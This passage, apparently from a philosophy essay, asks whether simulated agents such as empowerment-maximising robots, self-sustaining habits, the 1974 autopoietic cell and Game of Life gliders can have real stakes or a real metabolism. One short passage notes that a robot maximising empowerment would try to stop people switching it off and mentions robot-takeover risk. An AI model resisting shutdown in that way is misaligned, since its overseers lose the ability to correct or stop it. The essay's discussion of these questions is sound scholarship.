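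They argue that some situations can be worse than others even for an agent that stays intact until it is destroyed. An agent on a narrow bridge in a high wind is undamaged whether it stands in the middle or at the side, but it is more likely to be blown off from the side. This is a good point in favour of simulated agents, since many of them function normally until the program deletes them. Di Paolo needed adaptivity to rank non-fatal events, but the odds of survival can also rank them.

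But Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious. Without precariousness, the value is less independent of the designer than it looks, because the programmer still has to write "maximise". If the programmer wrote "minimise" instead, the grid agent would head for corners and, where possible, shut itself in. As with a set point of 0, nothing about the agent would make this a mistake.

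If an agent had to keep finding energy and repairing itself to avoid falling apart, minimising its empowerment would destroy it, whatever the programmer had wanted. Such an agent would therefore have a use for its options beyond the instruction to keep them. Precariousness also makes losing those options harmful. An agent that doesn't decay can stay walled in for a million steps and carry on as before when someone removes the walls. Guckelsberger and Salge observe that physical decay would eventually destroy a robot left switched off, but simulated agents don't decay unless someone programs them to.

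Even in nature, an organism can be alive with almost no empowerment. A dormant seed, for example, has almost no influence over what happens to it until rain arrives. Guckelsberger and Salge also admit that they assumed a boundary between agent and world rather than showing that the agent maintains one.

They note that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to stop anyone from switching it off. This would be a problem for its owner, but it wouldn't show that the robot had anything to lose. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) says that AI researchers have overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, with no agency or motivations of their own. He concludes that the blame for any risk of robots taking over may lie exclusively with the human users, because "the robots could not care less". He may be right about the blame, but a robot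 could defend its survival without caring about it.

Others have considered what would happen if machines did acquire motives of their own. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) recommends confronting artificial agents with vulnerability and mortality, partly so that they learn to care for themselves and others. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, however, Hossaini considers the emergence of strong biological-style agency a more plausible threat than runaway intelligence. Hossaini contrasts organisms, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain themselves, with current AI systems, whose aims come from outside.

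### Habits in place of lives

Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that designers might give robots the means to acquire a "way of life", meaning habits, instead of life itself. The robot would then conserve a pattern of behaviour, which can exist only as long as the robot keeps repeating it.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) simulated this idea in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. They compare a habit to a path across a field. People prefer to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. If they stop, the grass grows back and the path disappears.

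In the simulation, the readings of a robot's sensors and motors at any moment define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves about, the program records *nodes*. Each node stores a point, the direction and speed at which the readings were changing there, and a weight. When the robot's readings come close to that point again, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before and draws them towards the familiar region. Closer and heavier nodes have more influence. The weight *w* of each node changes according to

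dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here *d* is 1 when the robot's readings match the node's point exactly, and it falls quickly towards 0 as they move away. Each reading is scaled from 0 to 1, and *d* drops to 0.1 at a distance of about 0.05. A new node starts with a weight of 0. It loses 1 per unit of time while the robot is elsewhere and gains 9 per unit while the robot is exactly at its point, so its weight holds steady if the robot spends about a tenth of its time there. A node that the robot never revisits has about 15% of its original influence after 1,000 units of time.

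In one experiment, another controller steered a two-wheeled robot towards a light for 100 units of time before the nodes took over. The robot went on approaching the light, even though the researchers kept moving it to random positions. The behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes could have stayed effective without reinforcement. Another experiment used no training and began with 5,000 randomly generated nodes. The robot settled into repeated movements, which Egbert and Barandiaran sorted by eye into five kinds, including a path around the light in the shape of a square with rounded corners.

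Unlike the connections in Iizuka and Di Paolo's preference robot, which lasted without upkeep, these habits are precarious. If something prevents Egbert and Barandiaran's robot from carrying out a habit, the nodes fade and the habit disappears. The program also records a new node wherever the existing ones have become too sparse or too weak, so a habit can outlast its original nodes, much as an organism outlasts its molecules.

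The objection about imposed norms is also weaker against a habit of this kind than against an energy counter. Egbert and Barandiaran chose the rate at which nodes fade, but the rate is the same for every node, and no rule in the program defines a habit or specifies when one ends. Whether a habit lasts depends on the movements that make it up, the robot's body, its surroundings and its other habits.

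It is much harder to say who loses anything when a habit ends. The robot seems to lose nothing, since its body is unaffected and it may simply fall into another habit. The habit doesn't seem to lose anything either, since hardly anyone believes that a smoking habit is worse off when the smoker quits. Egbert and Barandiaran say that habits can harm the organism that has them. People who lose a way of life suffer a loss because it served or expressed other concerns of theirs, and the simulated robot has no other concerns.

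Enactivists might reply that these habits lack adaptivity, so we shouldn't expect them to have stakes yet. Egbert and Barandiaran say that some habits may be better than others at persisting when conditions change, but had not explored this in detail. Their equations suggest that habits would have difficulty being adaptive. As a habit's nodes fade, they lose influence to any newer nodes nearby, so the habit is least able to maintain itself when it is closest to disappearing, which is when an adaptive system would act to save itself.

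A group of habits might do better if some of them led the robot back to situations where it would repeat the others. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit is enough for genuine autonomy or whether it takes a self-regulating ecology of them. Such an ecology may also be hard to recognise. Froese and Ziemke wrote in 2009 that a cell's membrane helps biologists see where the living system is, but that nobody yet knew how to identify an autonomous system made only of patterns of activity.

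## Can a simulated system produce itself and fall apart?

In most computer models of cells, the modeller writes the rule that kills the cell. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) surveyed such models in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* and found very little consistency in how they handle death. In one detailed model of *E. coli*, the bacterium dies once a hole in its wall passes a critical size. McShaffrey and colleagues call this kind of limit extrinsic. An intrinsic limit comes from what a system's own processes need to keep regenerating the system.

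A few models have intrinsic limits. Their programs contain rules for particles or grid squares but none for the individual, which lasts only while its parts keep remaking one another. Such an individual can fall apart piece by piece, whereas the record with 20 units is deleted by its program in a single operation.

### A cell made from three kinds of particle

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published the best-known model of this kind in 1974. It applies five rules to three kinds of particle on a two-dimensional grid: a raw material called substrate, a catalyst, and links that can form a membrane.

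1. Substrate, catalyst and free links move at random into neighbouring spaces.
2. Two substrate particles near the catalyst can combine into one link. The catalyst stays as it was.
3. A link can bond with up to two other links. Bonded links form chains, which stay in place, and a chain can close into a ring.
4. Substrate can pass through a chain, but the catalyst and free links can't.
5. Any link, free or bonded, may decay at random into two substrate particles.

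*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the model's cell as a membrane enclosing a catalyst that cannot cross it. The membrane is a ring of links. Substrate drifts in through the ring, and the catalyst turns some of it into new links, which can't get out. When a link in the ring decays, it leaves a gap, which closes if a free link inside drifts into it and bonds with both ends. If none arrives in time, the catalyst may drift out. New links then form elsewhere, and the old ring decays without repair.

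Suppose the ring has 16 links and each has a 1% chance of decaying at each step. A gap then opens about once every seven steps. After 200 steps only about two of the original 16 links remain, so a ring that is still closed consists almost entirely of replacements, much like Jonas's organisms.

None of the five rules refers to a cell or sets how large a gap is fatal. Whether a gap is fatal depends on how many free links are inside the cell, how quickly they move and how soon the next link decays. To make this cell survive larger gaps, a programmer would have to change how links form, move, bond or decay, or the number of particles, whereas the record's limit is a separate number that can be changed directly.

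When McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in 1997, they found that the published description left out an interaction that the phenomenon depended on. They rediscovered this interaction only by examining unpublished source code for an early version. In a separate review of the 1974 algorithm, McMullin also found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the published results.

The missing rule is chain-based bond inhibition, which prevents a free link from bonding while it is next to a link in the middle of a chain. Without it, the free links inside the membrane bond with one another and stop moving, so few are left to drift into a gap. With the rule, most links inside a small membrane stay free because the membrane is close by. The links on either side of a gap have only one bond each, so they don't prevent a free link from bonding there and repairing the membrane.

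This episode shows how much the cell depends on its programmers. They didn't decide when it dies, but they had to find a chemistry in which it could live, and five plausible rules were not enough. They also gave it a catalyst that never decays and that the cell never makes. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, lists as still disputed whether an autopoietic network must produce all its components, and if it must, the 1974 cell does not qualify as autopoietic.

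### Holes, movement and metabolism

Bourgine and Stewart's 2004 model describes a similar cell mathematically in three dimensions. Raw material passes through the membrane, whose inner surface helps convert it into a repair component. Pieces of the membrane decay and leave holes, which the repair component can either fill or escape through. More holes let more of the repair component leak out, so a membrane with too many holes will keep gaining more. The model's contribution was to describe this balance as a random process defined only over the states in which the cell still holds together.

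Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki added movement in 2008. Their cell shifts as it rebuilds its membrane, and it can travel towards places richer in substrate. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes another descendant of the 1974 model, which moves under the influence of substrate flowing across the grid. In both cases, the cell's movement affects its supply of material for repairs.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo tied behaviour to metabolism more closely in 2010. They simulated a bacterium that swims in a straight line, tumbles into a new direction and swims again. Most models of this behaviour, called chemotaxis, give the bacterium a sensor for a particular chemical outside it, so it would swim towards anything that triggered the sensor, even something it couldn't digest. In the 2010 model, a product of the bacterium's metabolism influences how often it tumbles, so it tends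 to keep going when its metabolism is doing well and to turn when it isn't.

The bacterium doesn't need a separate sensor for each substance, because its steering depends on its metabolism. If its metabolism needs two resources at once, its steering reflects both. A poison that slows the metabolism will tend to repel the bacterium, even if no ancestor ever encountered that poison. Iizuka and Di Paolo had to select for a link between steering and inner stability, but here the link comes from the role the metabolic product already plays.

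Barandiaran and Egbert then asked how to measure what is good or bad for such an agent without choosing a target for it. In a 2014 paper separate from their work on habits, they coupled a simple metabolism to a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients. For each level of resources, they worked out which internal states the metabolism would recover from and which would lead it to run down to nothing. The second set is the *precarious region*, where the agent is still alive but will die unless its surroundings change.

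A much simpler equation than theirs conveys the idea:

dx/dt = rx² − x

Here *x* is the amount of a metabolic product that helps to make more of itself, and *r* is the supply of resources. The product forms at the rate *rx*² and breaks down at the rate *x*, so it increases only if *rx* is greater than 1. (A fuller model would also stop it from increasing forever.)

If *r* is 0.5, the agent is safe when *x* is above 2. When *x* is 1.6, the product forms at a rate of 1.28 and breaks down at a rate of 1.6, so the agent is dying, but it can still be rescued if *r* rises above 0.625. When *x* is 1, *r* has to rise above 1. The necessary increase in *r* therefore grows from 0.125 to 0.5 as the agent weakens.

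Barandiaran and Egbert call this necessary change in the surroundings the *normative field*. They count behaviour as following the agent's norms if its effects tend to go in the same direction as the field, as when a weakening bacterium swims towards food. Di Paolo's adaptivity required a way to rank non-fatal states, which the normative field supplies. It also answers the complaint about set points, since nobody wrote the threshold of 2 into the equation, and the threshold changes with the food supply.

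Gaul objects that the agent in a model of this type can't, strictly speaking, disintegrate, because the modeller writes the network of reactions into the equations, and the equations are still there when *x* reaches 0. He makes the same complaint about Bourgine and Stewart's model, where he also thinks the observer imposes the boundary. The threshold still isn't arbitrary, because the agent needs the product to make more of it and can't restart once none is left. But the agent hasn't disintegrated at that point; a quantity has only fallen to zero.

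### A glider in the Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, has simpler parts than the 1974 cell and no randomness. It consists of a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. At every step, the program counts how many of each square's eight neighbours are on, and updates all the squares together:

- a square that is off comes on if exactly three neighbours are on
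- a square that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on
- every other square is off at the next step.

A *glider* is a pattern of five squares that moves diagonally across the grid. In the drawing, # is a square that is on.

```
now            one step later

. # . .        . . . .
. . # .        # . # .
# # # .        . # # .
. . . .        . # . .
```

The top square and the left-hand square of the bottom row each have only one neighbour that is on, so they go off. The other three have two or three such neighbours and stay on. The square above the left end of the bottom row and the one below its middle were off, but each has exactly three neighbours on, so they come on. After four steps the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right.

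Now put one extra square near the glider, without touching any of the five:

```
. # . .
. . # .
# # # .
. . . .
. . . #
```

The extra square has no neighbours on, so it goes off at the first step. But in that step it also gives the square just below the right end of the glider's bottom row three neighbours on instead of two, so that square comes on when it would otherwise have stayed off. The pattern now has six squares on, two of which have too many neighbours on to survive the next step. It shrinks to five squares, then three, then two, and after the fifth step the grid is empty.

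Each square went on or off under the same rule that had kept the glider going. Nothing in the program refers to gliders, so it has no instruction to delete them.

Randall Beer has spent two decades working out what self-production would mean for such a pattern. He treats the update rule as a kind of chemistry, in which a square and its eight neighbours determine that square's next state. Each update is a process, and one process enables another when its result is one of the inputs to the other. He counts the off squares around the glider as its boundary, since any outside influence has to pass through them.

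On this reading, a glider occupies 22 squares, five on and 17 off. It has 16 possible forms because it alternates between two shapes, each of which can face four ways and be mirrored. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul mapped the full network of 352 processes, 22 for each form, and the 5,912 links between them. Some 32 of the processes receive links but send none. They belong to squares the glider leaves behind as it moves, which Beer and colleagues call waste.

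They then used the network to work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They considered every arrangement of 78 squares, enough to hold a glider and two layers of its surroundings. Among the arrangements with a glider in the middle, about 183 trillion let it last another step and about 144 quadrillion destroy it. If all those arrangements were equally likely, a glider would have about one chance in 786 of surviving the next step. Gliders do much better in practice because they often travel through empty parts of the grid.

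Gliders can also form without anyone drawing them. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer tracked how the density of gliders changes as they form, persist and break up on grids that start out random. At this very modest level, the Game of Life meets Froese and Ziemke's requirement that an individual form by itself.

### How much a glider proves

An observer still partly decides when a glider ends. Beer and colleagues count it as gone if its organisation is disrupted to any degree, but they admit that the limit would move if a pattern that immediately re-formed counted as having survived. The choice doesn't affect the example above, where nothing is left after five steps, but it would matter for milder disturbances. Biologists face a similar choice, as McShaffrey and colleagues describe cells that recovered after events once thought to commit them to dying.

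The glider also does little to make its own boundary. A bacterium's membrane exists only because the bacterium makes it, but the glider's boundary consists of off squares, which already fill an empty grid. Gaul nevertheless thinks a physical boundary is indispensable, because without one nothing distinguishes an individual from its surroundings. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013), by contrast, bases its model of early life on self-sustaining chemical processes that hold together in space without a membrane. If those processes count as individuals, it matters less that the glider does little to make its boundary.

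A harder case is the block, a two-by-two group of squares that are on, which never moves or changes if left alone. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the block, like the glider, meets both of Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis, closure and a boundary. If we switch off one of the four squares, the block repairs itself at the next step because the other three switch it back on. If we switch off two, the remaining two go off as well. Each square stays on only because the others do, so the block's own organisation limits how much damage it can survive. Even so, hardly anyone would say that anything matters to the block.

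Enactivists can agree, because they also require adaptivity, which neither pattern seems to have. A glider responds to the squares next to its boundary, and some disturbances change its direction without destroying it. But its survival also depends on squares one layer further out, which can't yet affect it. It therefore can't respond differently to a fatal situation and a harmless one that differ only in that outer layer, and it has no tendency to turn away from danger.

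Gaul argues, more radically, that an intrinsic limit already takes account of everything a system can do, so it makes no sense to say that the system changes course to avoid the limit. If a system survives, it was on a course to survive from the start. He accepts that situations can be good or bad for a system, but he thinks "good" and "bad" describe how the system behaves towards those situations, not how close it is to death.

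This conclusion seems hasty. A bacterium's chemistry and surroundings may have determined that it would swim away from poison, but we can still say that swimming saved it, because an otherwise similar bacterium that couldn't swim would have died. Gaul replies to such arguments that it is the observer who divides a system into a regulator and the rest. But in the 2010 bacterium the division corresponds to something definite, since the effect of metabolism on tumbling could be removed without altering the metabolism itself.

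### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of precariousness: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They use a glider as a toy model to illustrate all three. The kinds differ in which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge, and so will disintegrate without upkeep.

*Systemic* fragility concerns the whole individual. Beer and colleagues, citing the 2023 paper, say that a system can be fragile in this way only if its identity emerges from underlying material that it can decay into. The glider qualifies, since its squares are still on the grid after it disappears. So does the 1974 cell, which can dissolve into substrate and a stray catalyst. The record doesn't qualify, because the programmer defined it as a unit. An agent whose whole metabolism is an equation doesn't qualify either.

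*Processual* fragility concerns how the parts depend on one another. Gaul points out that the original definition of autopoiesis allowed trivial networks in which no process needed any other to continue. Most reactions in a living cell, by contrast, would be far too slow without enzymes that other reactions produce. In the glider, the square below the bottom row comes on only because three particular squares are on, and those squares depended on others a step earlier.

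*Thermodynamic* fragility is the tendency of physical things to run down unless a flow of energy prevents it. The glider can only represent this kind of fragility, because the Game of Life has no energy. A lone glider on an endless empty grid would travel forever without taking anything in, whereas a bacterium in water without nutrients would starve.

Beer and Di Paolo present their distinctions as the start of an analysis of precariousness, which they call one of enaction's core concepts. Di Paolo and Evan Thompson formally defined it in 2014. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) reports their view that a precarious system can't exist if any of the enabling relations between its processes ceases to hold. Taken literally, this definition requires processual fragility so strong that losing one relation brings down the whole system, and it doesn't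 mention energy. The block can lose a square and replace it, so "any" may be too strict.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) instead puts energy at the centre, tracing norms to thermodynamic precariousness. It borrows the philosopher Mark Bickhard's contrast between a candle flame and a bacterium. The flame keeps itself burning but can't do anything different when conditions get worse, while the bacterium can switch from swimming to tumbling. By this standard, the simulated bacterium from 2010 resembles a real one in how it regulates itself, although no energy flows through it except in the equations. The glider doesn't resemble even the flame, because it consumes nothing.

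*Pregnant Agencies* argues that organisms are precarious because they have to both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct, and too much of either would destroy the other. It does not treat decay as the main point, since everything far from equilibrium tends to decay. A cell would dissolve if it let everything through and run out of material if it let nothing through. The 1974 cell avoids most of this difficulty because its programmers made the membrane open to substrate and closed to the catalyst, so the cell never has to regulate what comes in.

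*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* also applies the word *precarious* to growing neural cellular automata, which are much less likely to fall apart. These are grids in which every square uses the same small neural network to update itself. Designers train the network so that a chosen shape grows and recovers from damage. The study found that the finished shape is never quite still, and that suppressing its small continual updates made it worse at recovering. This is good evidence that the shape depends on continuing activity. But recovering less well is less severe than falling apart, and the designers chose the shape that the activity preserves.

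Nobody has yet derived an intrinsic limit for anything close to a real cell. McShaffrey and colleagues say that current work has reached cellular automata such as the Game of Life, and that simulated chemical reactions and moving particles are the next steps. They add that even with a complete simulation of a cell's matter, it would be unclear which processes to count as essential.

The simple models still answer part of the objection about imposed norms. Somebody wrote the rules under which their parts decay, and could have written them differently. If the links in the 1974 model never decayed, a closed ring would last forever without its catalyst. The programmers chose to include decay, but they did not choose what the ring needs to withstand it, which follows from how its parts depend on one another. People have had to discover such requirements by studying the models, much as biologists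 do with real cells. For example, Conway's rules had been public for about half a century before Beer and colleagues derived the glider's full limit in 2024.

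## Is a simulated metabolism a metabolism or a description of one?

Gliders and the 1974 cell have limits that nobody wrote into their programs, but the cell's membrane is made of marks on a grid in a computer's memory, not molecules. If the program only describes a cell, the limit is also just part of the description, and a gap in the membrane no more endangers anyone than a gap in a drawing of a cell would.

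### Simulated rain

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known form of this objection in 1980. He noted that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make us wet, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He was arguing against the claim that a program could understand language, but the point is easy to extend to metabolism, since a program that models digestion can't digest a slice of bread.

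A common reply is that simulated rain does wet simulated people, but defenders of simulated organisms still have to show that these organisms are more than characters. A programmer can set a variable called "wet" to 1 for every simulated person caught outdoors. Sherlock Holmes also gets wet in stories, and the rain can be bad for Holmes in a story without being bad for anyone who exists.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related argument about consciousness in his 2025 paper on biological naturalism. He argues that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation, and he thinks it more likely depends on being alive. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, not what they are made of, can reply that the comparison with weather assumes what it is supposed to prove. Seth's argument is about feeling, so even if he is right, a simulated creature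 might still have stakes without feeling anything, as an oak does.

In 1989, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished a simulation from a *realisation*, an actual instance of the thing. By his definition, quoted in the entry *simulation* on Christian Hubert's website, a simulation maps observable aspects of a system onto symbols. A realisation replaces the system and has to do its job. An artificial heart is a realisation because it moves blood, whereas a computer model of a heart produces numbers about blood.

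The program's user supplies the mapping, and the same program can often take more than one. The equation dx/dt = *rx*² − *x* stood earlier for a metabolic product that helps to make more of itself. It could equally stand for a population of animals, with births at the rate *rx*², because two animals have to meet, and deaths at the rate *x*. If *r* is 0.5 and *x* starts at 1.6, *x* falls towards 0, which represents either a cell dying or a species dying out. Nothing in the computer determines which, so it is hard to believe that the run contains a real death.

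This argument works less well against a glider. The squares in the Game of Life don't stand for anything, so we don't need a mapping to find the glider or to see that it is gone. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee describes Tierra and similar artificial-life programs as models that disregard elementary physical laws altogether. That may be a fault in a model of a bacterium, but a defender of the glider doesn't claim the glider is a model of a bacterium.

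### Boden's three senses of metabolism

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher of cognitive science Margaret Boden asks how a creature must use energy to count as metabolising, and distinguishes three senses of "metabolism".

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy for its existence. Langton and Ray, two defenders of life in computers, have both pointed out that simulated creatures meet this condition, because they vanish if someone unplugs the computer. Any unsaved document meets it for the same reason, so the condition doesn't distinguish simulated creatures from other unsaved data.

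A stronger sense of metabolism requires each creature to have its own finite supply of energy, which it spends on its behaviour and without which it dies. Programs have imitated this since at least 1968, when a simulated rat had to choose between looking for warmth and looking for food. PolyWorld's organisms and the record with 20 units work the same way. Boden thinks they fail even this test, because their supplies are only simulations of energy. When a PolyWorld organism spends half its store on a long journey, the computer uses mains electricity to calculate the loss, and the store itself doesn't power anything.

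Biologists use "metabolism" in a still stronger sense. One of their main puzzles is how a body comes to exist and lasts, so they say a creature metabolises if it uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body. It has to synthesise the molecules it is made of. Because it tends towards disorder, like every physical thing, it must keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. Living things also store surplus energy, convert it into a form that many processes can use, such as the molecule ATP, and get rid of the waste.

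Boden tests this definition on *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game inhabited by simulated animals called norns. Each norn has a network of about 1,000 simulated neurons and a simulated biochemistry with 255 chemicals, which react, decay and catalyse one another's reactions. The designers used the chemicals to model glucose metabolism, poisons and antibodies. Steve Grand, the main designer, regarded norns as primitive forms of life, and some players mourned them when they died.

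Boden concludes that *Creatures* is "a simulation, not a realization", because it contains no actual glucose or metabolism. With 255,000 chemicals, the norns would be a better model of an animal but would still contain no glucose. The shorter journal version, Boden (1999), says that the strongest sense of metabolism also excludes robots without a biochemistry.

Most of the properties that biologists associate with life, such as reproduction, evolution and self-organisation, can arguably be defined in terms of information alone. Metabolism is the obvious exception, so some programs could count as alive if the definition of life left it out. Boden objects that the only reason to leave it out is a prior belief that life is abstract, which is the point in dispute. She adds that advances in biochemistry have strengthened the ordinary view that metabolism is essential.

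This is a good argument about life, but it shows less about stakes, because Boden doesn't claim that metabolism makes things matter to a creature. She even rejects Maturana and Varela's view that all living things are cognitive. One can accept that norns aren't alive and still ask whether only living things have something to lose.

### Decay as an instruction

Simulated bodies also decay differently from real ones. If each link in the 1974 cell has a 1% chance of decaying per step, the computer has to visit every link at every step, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and break the link if the number is below 0.01. On average it makes 100 draws for every link it breaks.

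A bacterium needs no such routine, because its membrane and proteins gradually break down on their own when its metabolism stops. In a program, the marks on the grid stay as they are unless the computer carries out a step that makes them decay.

A defender can reply that decay is still the default inside the simulation. Over any long stretch of simulated time, a ring with no catalyst falls apart, and only the cell's own activity can prevent that. If the computer does nothing, the ring stays intact only because no time passes on the grid, and a bacterium wouldn't decay either if no time passed.

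That seems right, but in chemistry the same laws govern both decay and repair, so nobody can switch off one and keep the other, whereas in the 1974 program they are separate rules. The Game of Life is closer to chemistry here, because a glider moves only if the squares behind it switch off. If squares never switched off, there would be no gliders to preserve. The complaint that decay is an optional addition by the programmer therefore applies to the 1974 cell, and even more to the record, but hardly to the glider.

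### Rules from outside

The philosopher and biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an organism makes its own parts and so has a goal nobody gave it, which is to go on existing. An algorithm, by contrast, operates within instructions, data and a computational environment that outside agents provide. Jaeger thinks this remains true when designers set the goals very indirectly, as in machine learning. He also denies that the patterns a program finds in data are emergent in the way a candle flame is, because the data already contained them.

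The 1974 cell is a useful test of this argument. Nothing that happens on the grid can change the rules its programmers fixed before it started, just as a bacterium can't change the laws of chemistry. But a bacterium does make the membrane and enzymes that control where reactions happen and how fast. The simulated cell also makes a ring that controls what happens next by keeping the catalyst in.

Jaeger could answer that the ring keeps the catalyst in only because a rule forbids catalysts from crossing chains. A real membrane has many other properties, such as dissolving in detergent, and a bacterium can die in ways that no biologist has yet listed. Jaeger says that organisms live in a *large world*, where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms exist in a *small world*, where everything is explicit. This difference between bacteria and the 1974 cell is real, but it is less clear why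 it should affect stakes, since a creature with only a few possible ways to die could still have something to lose.

His point about architecture is harder to answer. Engineers design computers to keep software as separate as possible from hardware, so that the same program can run on many machines, whereas an organism has no such division. A bacterium's enzymes physically act on other molecules. In the program, the processor reads that a catalyst is near a substrate, applies the rule and writes a link into memory. The simulated catalyst determines what the processor writes, but the processor does all the physical work.

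### Can meaning make any difference?

Tom Froese raised a difficulty for his argument from mortality two years later, in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (Froese and Taguchi, 2019). Froese and Taguchi keep the argument's conclusion but think enactivists have failed to explain how meaning itself could affect what an organism does. If physical processes already determine all of an organism's behaviour, meaning has no role of its own.

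If someone runs the 1974 model repeatedly and starts its random-number generator from the same value each time, the membrane will break for good at the same step in every run. Anyone who has the rules and the starting values can work out which step it is without mentioning that a gap is bad for the cell.

Froese and Taguchi accept that the difficulty applies to organisms too, so they propose a different concept of nature, in which physical conditions don't fully determine what living things do, even at the scale of whole organisms. That would separate organisms from the 1974 model as it normally runs. But indeterminacy doesn't supply any meaning, though it may allow meaning to have an effect. If a programmer took the model's random numbers from a Geiger counter, the starting values would no longer determine when the membrane broke, but this would hardly give the cell a concern for its membrane.

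A system may not need that room to have stakes. Drought is bad for an oak because the oak needs water to keep itself going. The drought can be bad for the oak without that badness having any effect of its own, beyond the effects of the lack of water. If Froese and Taguchi are right, enactivists have trouble explaining how concerns guide behaviour, but a fully determined system could still be better or worse off.

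### What survives simulation

A calculator app is in one sense a simulated calculator, since its buttons are only pictures, but it really adds 7 and 5. A game of chess on a screen is also a real game, though the pieces have no weight. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) regards the behaviour of AI agents built on language models as a kind of role play, but points out that when such an agent plays the part of an assistant and sends an email, the email is real.

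The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that a property survives simulation if it depends only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, since it then remains when we replace the parts and keep the pattern. Adding meets this test, but digestion doesn't, as Chalmers says, because metal parts arranged in the same causal pattern wouldn't break down food or release energy from it.

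By this test, a simulated metabolism isn't a metabolism in the biologist's sense either, and a defender of simulated stakes should concede this. The open question is whether being alive, or having something at stake, is more like digesting or more like adding.

Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life, thought that life, like adding, was "a property of the organization of matter" rather than of the matter itself. In a passage quoted in Binghamton University's *the logical mechanisms of life*, he assumed that an organism's "logical form" can be separated from its material basis. Boden reports that his ultimate aim was to create life in another medium, ideally a virtual one.

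Ray shared this aim. After Tierra, he planned a Digital Reserve, a virtual space that would use the spare capacity of a worldwide network of computers. Its creatures would move between machines in search of unused memory. Boden reports that Ray insisted it was an experiment in creating new forms of life.

Ray has a point about reproduction. After a Tierran creature has run, the computer's memory contains two copies of its code where there was one, so simulated copying is real copying, just as simulated addition is real addition. But the creature doesn't maintain itself. The memory keeps its instructions in place between its turns, and the creature never repairs a damaged one. According to Boden, Maturana and Varela didn't count self-copying as self-reproduction, and thought that the first living things might not have reproduced at all.

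The physicist Steen Rasmussen tried to show, without relying on any particular program, that life in a computer is possible. Rennard (2004) sets out his argument in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, and life is a physical process, so a computer can simulate life. Searle could accept all of this, since a computer can also simulate weather without producing any. Rasmussen adds that an artificial organism must perceive a reality that is as real to it as ours is to us, and that both realities have the same status.

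The argument depends mostly on the added premises. A world can be real *to* an organism only if the organism has a point of view, and critics deny that a simulated organism has one. Rennard concludes that the computational view of life remains a matter of faith.

In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) wrote that they knew of no convincing case of a living system in software, but also of no hard argument that life can't be modelled as a computational process. Even if it can, Searle's objection remains that modelling a process doesn't produce it, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

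### For whom would a virtual death be bad?

In *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), Chalmers also argues that virtual objects are real digital objects rather than fictions. He means that they are data structures in a computer that affect other data structures and the people who use them. A virtual tree isn't a tree, but unlike a tree in a novel, it exists. A virtual death is a real event in a data structure, because when the program deletes the record at 0 units, bits in the computer's memory change and the program stops updating the record.

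This answers the comparison with Sherlock Holmes, but an event can be real without being bad for anything. Deleting a shopping list from a phone is also a real event in a data structure, and if it is bad for anyone, it is bad for the person who needed the list.

We need to know what a virtual creature is before we can say that its death is bad for it. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, considers whether it could be pure information, a piece of hardware, a physical process in the hardware or an inhabitant of a separate artificial world. Pure information is a poor candidate because an abstract sequence of instructions, like a number, cannot die. Olson concludes that the claim that life can exist in computers must mean that programming can bring pieces of hardware to life.

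That conclusion suits the record better than the glider. The record can stay in one part of the memory for its whole existence, but a glider moves 25 squares in 100 steps. If the program stores each square in its own place in memory, the glider by then uses none of the memory it started in. In this respect it is like Jonas's organism, whose form lasts while its matter changes. It is more natural to call the glider a process that passes through the hardware, as a wave passes through water, although Olson argues that talk of processes leads back to the hardware in the end.

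A running glider also differs from a description of one. Erasing one square from a drawing of a glider leaves the other four unchanged, but removing one in the running program changes what happens to its neighbours. The squares in the program therefore really do depend on one another, whether or not anyone is watching.

The parts of a simulated metabolism really depend on one another, but so do the parts of a simulated storm, where the numbers for air pressure affect the numbers for wind. This dependence doesn't make anything wet or give anything a metabolism. It does mean that the program has an organisation as well as representing one. If organisation is enough for stakes, Searle's point that a simulated storm leaves nothing wet doesn't show that simulated agents lack them.

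Pattee seems to have thought that the right organisation could sometimes be enough for life. Binghamton University's *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically Inspired Computing* lecture notes (2024) report his view that no simulation, however good, is a realisation. But they also report his proposal that organisms that emerge inside an artificial environment may count as realisations if they can perform measurements, in the sense of sorting their surroundings into categories. Other researchers doubt that this kind of creative emergence is possible in a computer.

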